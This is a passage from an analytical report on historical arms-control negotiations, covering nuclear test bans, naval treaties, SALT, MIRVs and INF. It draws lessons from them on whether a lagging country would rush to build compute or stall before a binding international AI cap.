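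The administration had stated its other reasons for testing from the beginning, so it didn't adopt them because of the seismic stations. The September speech was also an attack on the House vote, so it would stress why tests were useful. But the statements make it hard to believe that verification was what kept the United States testing, since even perfect seismic data would not have met the administration's other conditions.

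The administration's handling of the data is stronger evidence of a pretext. A government that sincerely doubts a verification method has a reason to help test it. The Reagan administration would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American station sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred verification method. The seismologists refused, so they had to choose the sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, which Moscow seemed willing to accept. Van der Vink and Paine document that the White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

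CORRTEX was poorly suited to a total ban. It measures an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole, so someone has to dig the hole before the test. It could help enforce a 150-kiloton limit but could not detect a secret test. In 1988 Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior job at the Pentagon, wrote that some officials saw this limitation as a virtue, because the more time the two governments spent on methods irrelevant to a total ban, the easier it would be to fend one off. That year, Congress's technology office found that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

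Paine worked for NRDC, and Cochran ran its project, so neither was neutral. Gaffney's account is harder to dismiss because he opposed a test ban.

The Soviet record is mixed too. After resuming its own tests in February 1987, the Soviet government made the Americans switch off the Kazakh stations around the time of each test, and Cochran reported that the stations were off about half the time over the next two months. The Americans could still monitor for secret tests between the announced ones, but could not help measure Soviet explosions. FBIS Trends (1986), a US government analysis of foreign media, judged that Gorbachev had extended his moratorium mainly to increase pressure on Reagan through Western critics. The Soviet Union never had to show whether it would accept a full verification system, because the United States never took up the offer.

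The Senate approved the two older treaties in September 1990, with new inspection rules. Congress imposed a temporary halt on American testing in September 1992, six years after the first stations opened. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site, and Russia and France had stopped testing. Because of the stations, American supporters of a ban had a better argument, but they had not persuaded a government that wanted to keep testing.

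## Does the prospect of a binding cap make the laggard race first?

A government that expects a cap may speed up before the cap takes effect. In 1995 and 1996, France and China carried out ten nuclear tests in less than 15 months while their diplomats negotiated a treaty to ban all such tests. AI has no exact equivalent, since the United States and China have never faced a binding cap on it. In the closest case, Chinese companies bought chips and machinery before export controls tightened.

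### Three reasons to rush

A country might rush for any of three reasons:

- **A higher baseline.** If a freeze in place will fix a country's limit at whatever it has, the country gains by building more first.
- **Something to trade.** A country may start projects so that it can demand payment for giving them up.
- **Unfinished work.** A country may hurry to complete something the cap will ban, so that it can keep the results.

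How much a country gains by rushing depends on the type of cap. If China doubled its largest training run from 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to 3 × 10²⁵ just before a freeze in place, it would double its limit for as long as the freeze lasted. Under an equal ceiling of 10²⁶, it would gain very little, because it could train the larger model after signing. The United States would have more reason to hurry than China, since it would have to finish any model above the ceiling before the deadline.

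| Type of cap | What the laggard gains by rushing | What the leader gains by rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | A higher limit | A higher limit, and a wider gap if it builds faster |
| Equal ceiling | Little, because it can still grow up to the ceiling | A last model above the ceiling |
| Growth limited to a percentage | A larger base for later growth | A larger base for later growth |
| Growth limited to a fixed amount | Only what it adds before the deadline | Only what it adds before the deadline |
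| Ban above a capability threshold | A forbidden system, if it can build one in time | A forbidden system, with a better chance of building one in time |

Ten extra units built before the deadline become 22.5 after two years if the cap allows 50% growth a year, but remain ten if it allows a fixed amount of growth.

Unfinished work is worth completing before a cap takes effect only if the country can use it afterward. The owner of a trained model can copy it and run it for years, so a ban on training alone would reward a country for finishing a model before it took effect. If the ban also covered use, the country could run the model only in secret. Under any type of cap, a country may also collect things to trade away in the talks while the terms are still open.

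### Why both sides might rush and regret it

In the earlier example, a cap creates 100 units of value, 60 for the leader and 40 for the laggard. Suppose the cap takes effect in six months. A country that rushes alone takes four units from the other, but if both rush, the split stays at 60–40. The risk of losing everything is 1% a month, and each country that rushes adds one percentage point to that monthly risk.

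| Leader's payoff, laggard's payoff | Laggard holds back | Laggard rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 56.5, 37.7 | 49.6, 39.0 |
| Leader rushes | 56.7, 31.9 | 50.0, 33.3 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up worse off than if both had held back. The leader has much less reason to rush than the laggard, because it gains only 0.2 units by rushing if the laggard holds back and 0.4 if the laggard rushes. The four units matter more to a country that has 40 than to one that has 60, and the leader also has more to lose in a catastrophe. A slightly greater risk of catastrophe would therefore stop the leader from rushing, but not the laggard.

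A rush also requires some spare capacity. If companies in both countries already buy every chip they can get, the prospect of a cap cannot speed them up much. It could still change how they use the chips, such as by leading them to start a large training run early instead of serving customers.

### Lessons from climate bargaining

A country preparing for climate talks may choose technology that makes cutting emissions expensive, even when better technology would cost nothing extra to adopt. The worse technology is a believable commitment not to cut much, so other countries cut more themselves or offer better terms. Buchholz and Konrad (1994) developed this idea in *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, building on a working paper of the same title by Konrad (1992).

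Suppose a cut in one country's emissions is worth 30 to that country and 30 to its rival. With good technology, the cut costs the country 20, so it makes the cut without being paid and gains 10. With worse technology, the cut costs 32, so the country makes it only if the rival pays. The cut still creates a joint gain of 28, and if they split that evenly, each gets 14. The country is 4 better off for choosing worse technology, while the rival's gain falls from 30 to 14.

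Deliberately building worse AI would not help a laggard in the same way, because a weak competitor poses little threat. The equivalent would be to make restraint more difficult, for example by making its armed forces depend on each new generation of models or building data centers that are unusually hard to inspect. The government could then demand larger concessions for accepting a cap. If it demands more than the cap is worth to the other side, it gets a race instead.

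*Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) studies what happens when countries know they will negotiate later. In the model, two regions set their own policies in the first period and negotiate in the second. Suppose each region would clean up 20% of its factories in each period if it considered only the damage to itself, and 40% if it considered the damage to both regions.

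- An immediate deal leaves 20% of the factories dirty after two periods.
- A deal reached in the second period leaves 40% dirty.
- With no deal at all, 60% stay dirty.

Although both regions know a deal is coming, they clean up no more in the first period than they would without one. Beccherle and Tirole give two main reasons:

- **Brinkmanship.** A region with more dirty factories would pollute more if the talks failed. This makes failure worse for its rival, which will then pay more for a deal.
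- **Intertemporal substitution.** A region's share of the deal depends partly on how well it would do if the talks failed. It therefore prepares partly for failure, when it would clean up less, and invests less now.

The more bargaining power a region has, the more brinkmanship matters to it and the less intertemporal substitution does. If α is a region's share of the bargaining power and c is the damage each unit of its pollution does to its rival, then in the factory example the brinkmanship effect is αc and the intertemporal substitution effect is (1 − α)c. These add up to c, so a region ignores all the damage it does to its rival, whatever its bargaining power. In other versions of the model, brinkmanship is stronger, and a late deal can leave more pollution than no deal.

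Brinkmanship applies quite directly to AI. A laggard that builds up its training capacity makes a failure of the talks more frightening for the leader. But the laggard faces the added danger too, as it would in a climate dispute, and harm from AI may come much faster than harm from climate change.

Beccherle and Tirole also find that when each additional unit of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that commits to polluting heavily induces its rival to cut back. This effect is less likely in AI, since a stronger laggard makes the leader less careful in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

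Governments can also commit themselves through promises to companies. In the climate model, regions issue too many permits for future pollution before the talks, partly because companies that hold permits may resist losing them. Long contracts for data centers and electricity could have the same effect. A government that had promised AI companies ten years of electricity would find a cap harder to accept, even if it hadn't made the promise to strengthen its bargaining position.

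*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) examines how countries invest before talks that they expect to repeat. A country that has invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to make most of the cuts, while a country that has invested little can demand a larger quota. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the countries that prepared least can hold up a deal until they get better terms. Every country expects this, so they all invest less.

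Countries can even invest less in clean technology than they would with no agreement, because each expects the deal to reduce the climate problem anyway. A short agreement can therefore leave every country worse off than no agreement. Harstad finds that this is more likely when there are many countries and when clean technology is expensive and long-lasting. But once the investments are in place, each country gains by signing, so they cannot easily promise never to negotiate.

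The AI counterpart of clean technology would be safety research and verification tools. A government that expects a treaty to control the danger may spend less on both. Buying more chips, unlike buying more solar panels, adds to the danger, so a rush before a deal would more likely involve overinvestment in chips than underinvestment in anything. Chips lose value as better ones appear, which makes stockpiling less attractive, but a cap that kept new chips off the market would let old ones hold their value for longer.

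Harstad's result about repeated talks is probably the most useful one for AI. A short agreement may be easier to reach, as in Fearon's model, but the next negotiation then comes sooner, which is another reason to rush. In Harstad's model, countries invest well during most of a long agreement and hold back as it nears its end.

He also considers keeping the old limits in force until the countries agree on new ones. If those limits are strict, a country that has neglected clean technology badly needs a new deal and bargains from a weak position, so it has a reason to invest in that technology before the talks. For AI, the old cap could either expire, starting a race, or stay in force while the two countries talk. Extra chips are a strong threat if the cap expires but may sit idle if it stays in force. In the climate model, countries always obey the limits they have signed, which would not be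 a safe assumption for an AI agreement.

### The last French and Chinese nuclear tests

France and China knew roughly when the test ban would arrive. When Congress halted American tests in 1992, it set September 30, 1996 as the target date for a treaty. In October 1993, China promised to help conclude one "no later than 1996".

UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how France and China slowed the talks to protect their testing programs. France wanted to avoid major decisions until after its elections in May 1995. When the Mexican chairman prepared a full draft treaty in mid-1994, the French ambassador threatened to leave the talks, and the chairman dropped it. China, which was carrying out two tests a year at the time, also opposed the draft, though less loudly. Its diplomats often complained that others were rushing them and made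 clear that the talks should end no earlier than 1996.

On May 11, 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, agreed to extend it indefinitely and called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" in testing. Four days later, China exploded a bomb of 85 to 110 kilotons, and it tested another that August. UNIDIR reports a claim that China had planned the May test for earlier in the month and postponed it only because diplomats from the other nuclear powers intervened.

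On June 13, 1995, the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended a three-year halt to nuclear testing and announced up to eight tests between that September and May 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995), he said France needed the tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable and to collect data for computer simulations that would replace live tests. He also wanted to finish in time to sign the test ban. A panel of military experts had told him that laboratory substitutes had to be ready by 2002. *France's last few tests*, a defense of the decision in The Independent, said the 1992 halt had come "a little too early" for France to gather the data that other nuclear powers already had.

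France carried out six of the eight tests. The last, on January 27, 1996, had a yield of 120 kilotons, according to *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test* by the CTBTO, the body preparing to enforce the ban. Chirac announced the end of French testing the next day.

China tested again on June 8, 1996. In its *Letter dated 8 June 1996 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1996) justified a "minimal number" of tests by citing other countries' huge nuclear arsenals and the danger that one of them would strike first. It promised one more test before September, to ensure that China's weapons were safe, and then a halt. China held that test on July 29. The Chinese government's *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (1996) announced a moratorium starting the next day. The treaty opened for signature on September 24,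 and both countries signed it immediately.

This fits the unfinished-work motive well. The ban did not set limits based on past tests, so neither France nor China could raise its baseline by testing more, and neither offered to cancel its tests in return for payment. They also had the most left to learn. The Independent reported that Britain and the United States had started earlier on combining old test data with better computer programs, and believed they could maintain their weapons without further explosions. The United States, as the leader in simulation, had little reason to rush, although the Pentagon pressed for a treaty that would still allow small explosions.

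China rushed less than France did. It held two tests in 1995 and two in 1996, the same pace as before, and mainly tried to prevent an early treaty. France went from no tests in three years to six in about five months.

The French tests may have made the ban easier for France to accept. By August 1995, before the series began, France had agreed to a ban on explosions of any size, though it had earlier wanted to allow tests of 100 to 300 tons. It later closed and dismantled its test sites. The announcement of the tests also provoked worldwide protests, which UNIDIR credits with leading President Clinton to support a complete ban. A last round of work can therefore clear the way for an agreement. But an extra nuclear test mainly gave France data about weapons it already had, while a last AI training run might produce a system much more dangerous than any before it.

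### Monitoring was well advanced by then

Seismologists were already trying out a global system for detecting explosions when France and China held these tests. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, describes the trial, which began full operation on January 1, 1995. A year later, 45 countries were sending data to a single center from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. The plan was for about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations. In regions with enough stations, the system detected and located events about as well as theory predicted.

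The system still had uneven coverage, some poor communication links, and incomplete protection against data tampering. The trial also covered only seismic waves. The treaty's designers wanted to monitor radioactive particles and sound in the air and oceans as well, but those methods were less developed. Even so, seismologists in Australia measured China's last test, which was probably only one to five kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

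This advanced monitoring did not prevent the rush, because the treaty date left enough time for a series of tests. It probably did not cause the rush either, since Congress chose the target date more than two years before the trial began, and UNIDIR calls the monitoring system the least politically contentious part of the talks. But monitoring helped make a permanent ban realistic, so France had to treat its next series of tests as its last.

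### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese chip buyers have faced several deadlines set by American export controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American restrictions. About $4 billion worth was due for delivery in 2024. Washington banned sales of those chips in October 2023, so the companies had ordered too late to receive most of them.

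Imports of chipmaking machines show the effect of a deadline more clearly. By Bloomberg's calculations from Chinese customs data, China imported almost $40 billion of this equipment in 2023, 14% more than in 2022. In December 2023, the month before new Dutch restrictions took effect, it imported about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. That was roughly ten times the figure a year earlier. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, put sales of chipmaking equipment in China at $49.6 billion in 2024, up 35%. Stockpiling accounts for only part of the yearly increase, because China was also expanding its factories for ordinary chips, but the December jump is harder to explain any other way.

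Chinese companies also bought memory early. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of the year. The United States restricted sales of this memory that December. Because memory is Huawei's main bottleneck, the stockpile could support its production of AI chips for some time. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of its H20 chips in the 2025 quarter when Washington began requiring a license to export them to China.

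These purchases show that Chinese companies can respond quickly to an expected restriction, but they are weak evidence of how Beijing would behave before an agreed cap. An embargo stops a country from buying more chips but not from using those it has, so early purchases keep nearly all their value. A cap might require China to declare its chips and could limit how it used them. China can also delay a cap by refusing to sign until it is ready, as it did with the test ban, but it cannot delay an American embargo that way.

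Companies stock up before an embargo to stay in business while their foreign rivals carry on freely. An agreed cap would restrain those rivals as well, so a Chinese company would have less to fear from running short. A government that expected a freeze on chip stocks, however, would have an extra reason to buy, because each chip would raise its limit. But the leader could respond to a visible rush by refusing to sign, a risk that buyers do not face when the leader has already decided on an embargo.

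### Does ready verification start the rush or cut it short?

A country has little reason to prepare for a cap it does not expect to bind. In the six-month example, suppose the four extra units are worth something only if the cap takes effect. If the leader holds back, the laggard rushes only when it thinks the chance of a cap is above about 63%. The leader's threshold is about 94% if the laggard holds back. Verification tools that raised the chance of a cap from 50% to 80% would therefore make the laggard rush, but not the leader.

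Real chips are useful in a race even without a cap, so a laggard that is already racing may not need the prospect of a cap to encourage it. The calculation applies best to things valuable mainly because of the cap, such as a project started to be traded away or a training run brought forward to beat the deadline.

Having verification tools ready also shortens the time available to rush before the cap takes effect. If the cap took effect one month after the announcement instead of six, and each country could gain only a sixth as much by rushing alone, both might still rush, but their combined loss would be 2.0 units instead of 10.9. The loss would fall less if companies could place large orders or start long training runs on the first day.

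The worst case is when everyone expects verification but nobody can use it yet. A government that expects reliable inspections in 18 months has good reason to expect a binding cap and plenty of time to prepare. Beccherle and Tirole list the lack of reliable measurement among the reasons that countries put off binding climate commitments, and countries gain from brinkmanship during such delays. That government might also stall until the tools are ready, as the laggard did in the earlier example, and use the delay to build.

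A cap on declared data centers could start before countries had time to build many new ones. Tools for checking training runs are further off, and a company could finish several large models before the tools were ready. Announcing a cap on training well before then would therefore encourage a bigger rush than announcing a cap on data centers. Negotiators could weaken the incentive to rush by backdating the baseline, but only if they could establish what each country had on the earlier date.

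Having verification available could encourage a laggard to hide chips before it signs a cap. If it expects a count of its declared data centers, it may first move some chips elsewhere or buy more through smugglers. In the simple version of Gan's model, doubling the laggard's usable computing power cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to about ten. Chips hidden before signing would therefore give the leader less time to respond to a breakout, even if every declared data center passed inspection.

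## Who stalled in past arms talks, and did the gap or verification decide it?

In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles and refused an American offer to freeze them. In 1972, with more missile launchers than the United States, it signed a freeze. By then both countries also had satellites that could count launchers, so either the narrower gap or better verification might explain the change. Four other negotiations help separate the two explanations.

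### Japan settles for 60%

In 1921 Britain had the world's largest navy, the United States was building warships faster than anyone else, and Japan was a strong third. That November, President Warren Harding and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington and proposed an American plan, printed in Harding and Hughes' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Under it, the naval powers would stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had.

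Japan accepted the idea of naval limits but held out for a higher ratio. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japanese planners wanted a battle fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one, and American planners would allow no more than 60%. Naval officers on both sides thought that difference could decide a war in Japan's home waters.

Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, gave way within three months. In return he obtained Article XIX of the treaty, which banned new fortifications on certain Pacific islands, making it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, says he overruled angry naval officers because Japan needed sound finances and good relations with the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points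 out that he also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own.

An unrestrained race would probably have left Japan further behind, because the American economy was so much larger. The United States also had reason to settle early, because Congress was unlikely to pay for all the ships the navy had planned. Congress had also voted overwhelmingly for naval talks, which, according to The National Interest, forced Harding to act. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht uses the treaty to argue that such deals become possible only when a race starts to hurt the leading countries. In his account, Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

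Secrets can hold up a deal for a long time, but they did little harm at the Washington Naval Conference because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables. The codebreakers learned that Katō could accept 60% of American capital ship tonnage if he had to, so Hughes could safely refuse to go higher.

The Washington treaty had no inspectors, but capital ships took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. This was as true in 1919 as in 1922, so verification cannot explain why the treaty came when it did. Verification may help explain which ships the treaty covered. The reference article *Washington Naval Conference* notes that the powers agreed on a ten-year halt to capital ship construction and a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, but could not agree on cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The competition moved to those ships. Japanese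 officers never stopped resenting the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### The Soviet Union waits for parity

President Lyndon Johnson offered to freeze strategic missiles and bombers in January 1964, when an 18-nation disarmament conference reopened in Geneva. In *Radio and Television Remarks on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964), he said he hoped future generations would remember that year as a turning point away from war. Hansard (1964) records a British minister telling Parliament in July that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal". Johnson renewed the offer two years later in *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on Its Reconvening in Geneva* (1966), adding that the United States would explore significant reductions if the freeze talks made progress.

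*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, explains that the Soviet Union refused a freeze because it was behind and a freeze would have cemented American superiority. President Richard Nixon later put the American advantage during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at ten to one.

The Soviet government put off talks but never fully ruled them out. In February 1967 Premier Aleksey Kosygin agreed in principle to discuss strategic weapons, but when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, he changed the subject whenever Johnson raised them. He had no authority from the Politburo to bargain. American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1968, compared with 1,054 American ones. The Soviet Union was building fast, and according to Kieninger, its leaders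 wanted to negotiate only once they had reached parity. In June 1968 Kosygin wrote that he was ready to exchange views "more concretely".

Poor verification could have been one reason the Soviets refused Johnson's freeze in 1964. The freeze covered the characteristics of missiles as well as their number, and checking those characteristics would have meant inspecting Soviet factories. Poor verification is a weaker explanation for 1967, because by then the CIA was tracking Soviet launcher construction closely enough to report that it had sped up, and Kosygin still refused to discuss even a simple limit on numbers.

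The wait for parity accounts for only about half of the eight-year delay. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 stopped the talks from opening that autumn. Nixon, who won the election in November, told Moscow he would not be bound by any agreement Johnson made, and his administration did not begin exploratory talks until November 1969. He also wanted to tie progress to Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War.

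Each government then tried to limit the weapons that worried it while continuing to build the ones it wanted. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* says Moscow preferred a deal on missile defenses alone, which would have let it keep modernizing its missiles. Soviet negotiators quickly accepted an April 1970 American proposal to confine missile defenses to the two capitals and offered to sign a separate agreement that year. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, refused because he wanted to use the issue to slow the Soviet missile buildup. The two governments signed a treaty on missile defenses two years later, together with the missile freeze. These agreements are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

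The Soviet Union kept adding intercontinental missiles during the talks, going from about 1,000 to about 1,500 at some 200 a year, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The number of American launchers had not changed since 1967. Because SALT I froze launchers roughly where they stood, each extra year of bargaining raised the limit the Soviet Union would eventually get.

The final terms gave each country a lead of a little over 50% on a different measure. The Soviet Union could keep 1,607 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, but the White House calculated that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones about 3,700. A U.S. Department of Defense history describes the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for American advantages in accuracy and warhead numbers.

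Waiting also hurt Moscow. In January 1965 Johnson authorized the American multiple-warhead program, which the Soviet buildup of missile defenses helped to justify. A freeze he had offered a year earlier would probably have prevented the program. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up on launchers but fallen behind on multiple warheads, which neither side had deployed when Moscow first refused to sign.

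### Two offers to ban multiple warheads

The leader stalled first on that technology, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets.

The United States began flight tests of MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets, in August 1968. By June 1969 it had run seven tests on its main land-based missile and scheduled 21 more over the following year, while the Soviet Union had not started testing. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with a ban on both MIRVs and missile defenses. Nixon would not let him propose this to the Soviet delegation. In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the White House offered a ban on MIRVs, and the Soviet Union responded by proposing a different ban.

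| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union from ever testing a MIRV, while the United States, which finished its own tests that summer, could have legally manufactured and stored thousands. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing while preventing American production.

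Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Moscow, and that Kissinger demanded inspections because he knew the Soviet government would refuse them. The delegation asked to add a production ban, which would have closed the loophole, but Washington refused. A member of the delegation later told the broadcaster WGBH that, according to senior Soviet officials, their government would have accepted a testing ban even though it was behind. Kissinger believed it would not have. The Soviet counteroffer, which allowed testing, suggests that he may have been right, but the White House never made the proposal that would have settled the question.

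Verification mattered more in this case than in any of the others because a ban on MIRVs was easiest to verify before either side had finished testing them. Satellites and radar could probably have detected flight tests, and several groups of American experts thought they could monitor a ban without inspectors, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Once a country had tested a MIRV thoroughly, however, satellite images could not show whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. The leader thought it had the most to gain by continuing during the same period when a ban would have been easiest to verify. The side that was behind also had a reason to delay. Before the talks began, Time magazine predicted that Moscow would put off serious dealings until it had caught up.

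Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how long the American lead in warheads would last. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident that the United States would keep it throughout the five-year agreement. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. The American disarmament agency had warned in 1969 that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles, with eight warheads each, could carry 3,200 by 1978.

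The United States, which led in MIRVs, now wanted the freeze it had avoided. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed a ban on testing MIRVs on Soviet land-based missiles, which would have left the United States as the only country with such weapons. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he suggested a trade in which the Soviet Union would have more missiles overall and the United States more with MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers. That November, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRV launchers each. This was only the outline of a treaty, and the talks stalled again over bombers and cruise missiles.

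Negotiators later got around the verification problem by counting every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. This rule made it possible to verify a high ceiling on MIRVed missiles, but by then it was too late for a ban.

### A freeze offer from the side that was ahead

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was well ahead in land-based intermediate-range missiles in Europe. It was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital, and the United States had nothing comparable there. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles from late 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary.

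Brezhnev proposed a freeze in February 1981. In March 1982 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying SS-20s in its European territory if the West did not prepare to deploy missiles of its own. A freeze would have let the Soviet Union keep its missiles and stopped the American ones before any arrived. President Ronald Reagan had already proposed that neither side have any such missiles, which would have required the Soviet Union to destroy the ones it had deployed in return for the United States not sending its own to Europe.

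The two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss woods in July 1982. Under it, each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up its fastest missile. Both governments rejected it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, so the agreement came when the United States had built enough missiles to trade but was still well short of parity. Reagan's 1981 offer had asked Moscow to give up missiles in return for a promise, while under the 1987 treaty both sides gave up missiles.

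Historians disagree about how much the American deployment contributed to the treaty. The talks collapsed when the deployment began and the treaty took four more years, so the deployment didn't produce a deal by itself. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power during those years, wanted to reduce military spending. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that an agreement on these missiles also limit American research on missile defense in space.

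Better verification arrived at nearly the same time as the treaty. Satellites could see missile bases but could not find spare missiles in storage, so a reliable limit needed inspectors. The Soviet government refused them in the early 1980s and accepted them under Gorbachev, while Washington backed away from its most intrusive demands, as Coe and Vaynman describe. The technology had changed little, so the new Soviet attitude to inspection was probably part of the same political change that made the treaty possible. A complete ban was also easier to check than a limit of 75, because any missile inspectors found after the deadline would be a violation.

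### China waits for the others to come down

China has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that it has far fewer weapons. Wu (2019) put its arsenal at around 290 warheads, compared with American and Russian stockpiles of 3,800 and 4,350, not counting retired weapons. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said in July 2020 that if Washington were ready to come down to China's level, China "would be happy to participate the next day". He added that he knew it would not happen (Arms Control Association, *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*). That October, he told Kommersant that it might not happen in his lifetime (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, 2020).

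*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in November 2025, still asked the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions". The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes this demand as Beijing's longstanding justification for avoiding serious talks. When President Trump spoke in October 2026 of consulting Moscow and Beijing about denuclearization, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson again called it unfair to include China. Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026) reported the reply and cited Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420.

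China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020, and the American advantage has fallen from about 20 to one to about eight to one, counting retired warheads. This looks like stalling, though China does not seem to be waiting for equal numbers. At its average pace since mid-2020, it would need about 75 more years to reach the present American total. It also refused to join arms talks when its arsenal was growing slowly. China more likely wants a force large enough to survive an attack. With such a force, even an unequal cap would be less dangerous for it.

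Fu gave another reason for caution that has more to do with verification. He told Kommersant that because China's forces were so limited, it needed to keep a "certain degree of ambiguity" about their size. Satellite images can show how many missile silos there are but not which ones are loaded, and a full count would help an attacker more against a few hundred warheads than against several thousand. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between verification and security, and it is worse for the smaller power.

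Washington and Beijing are also disputing verification, though over a different agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet talks about an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's sites. Chinese officials denied proposing the visits.

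On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they agreed on no limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's published statement left out the usual demand that the larger powers make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would still leave the United States with about five times as many weapons as China, so if Trump described the offer accurately, Beijing is asking for much less than when Fu asked for equality. But one omission and one secondhand remark are weak evidence of a change in policy.

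### Early or late, but seldom in between

Five famous negotiations are a small sample. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, Bas and Coe (2018) studied a larger one, the deals that governments have made or failed to make with countries trying to build nuclear weapons. Their theory predicts that such deals come either early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success.

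A late deal has to be more generous because the country has more to give up. It is also easier to enforce, because a country that breaks it is so close to a bomb that its enemies would attack at once, whereas breaking an early deal brings sanctions. Between these two stages, neither kind of deal works well. Bas and Coe find that the historical record supports these predictions.

They also find that a country will refuse an early offer if it expects the leader to make a generous one later. Suppose an early deal is worth 10 to the country, a late one is worth 25, and it gets nothing if the late deal fails. It should then refuse the early deal whenever it thinks the chance of reaching the late one is above 40%.

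The Soviet Union's conduct between 1964 and 1972 looks much like this. It turned down an early freeze and received a better one once it had built more missiles. The theory applies poorly to China, partly because it requires that costly conflict follow if there is no deal, and nobody is threatening to attack China for expanding its arsenal to 600 warheads. An AI laggard with its own nuclear weapons would probably be in China's position, threatened with a faster race rather than an attack.

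### Did parity, cost, fear or verification set the date?

| Talks | Who was ahead | Who offered a freeze or cap | Who delayed | What outsiders could check | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1921–22 | United States and Britain | United States | Japan, for three months | Capital ships, from outside the shipyards | The cost of the race, and a ban on new island bases |
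| Missile launchers, 1964–72 | United States at first | United States | Soviet Union until 1968, then both | Launchers by satellite, but not factories | Soviet parity in launchers |
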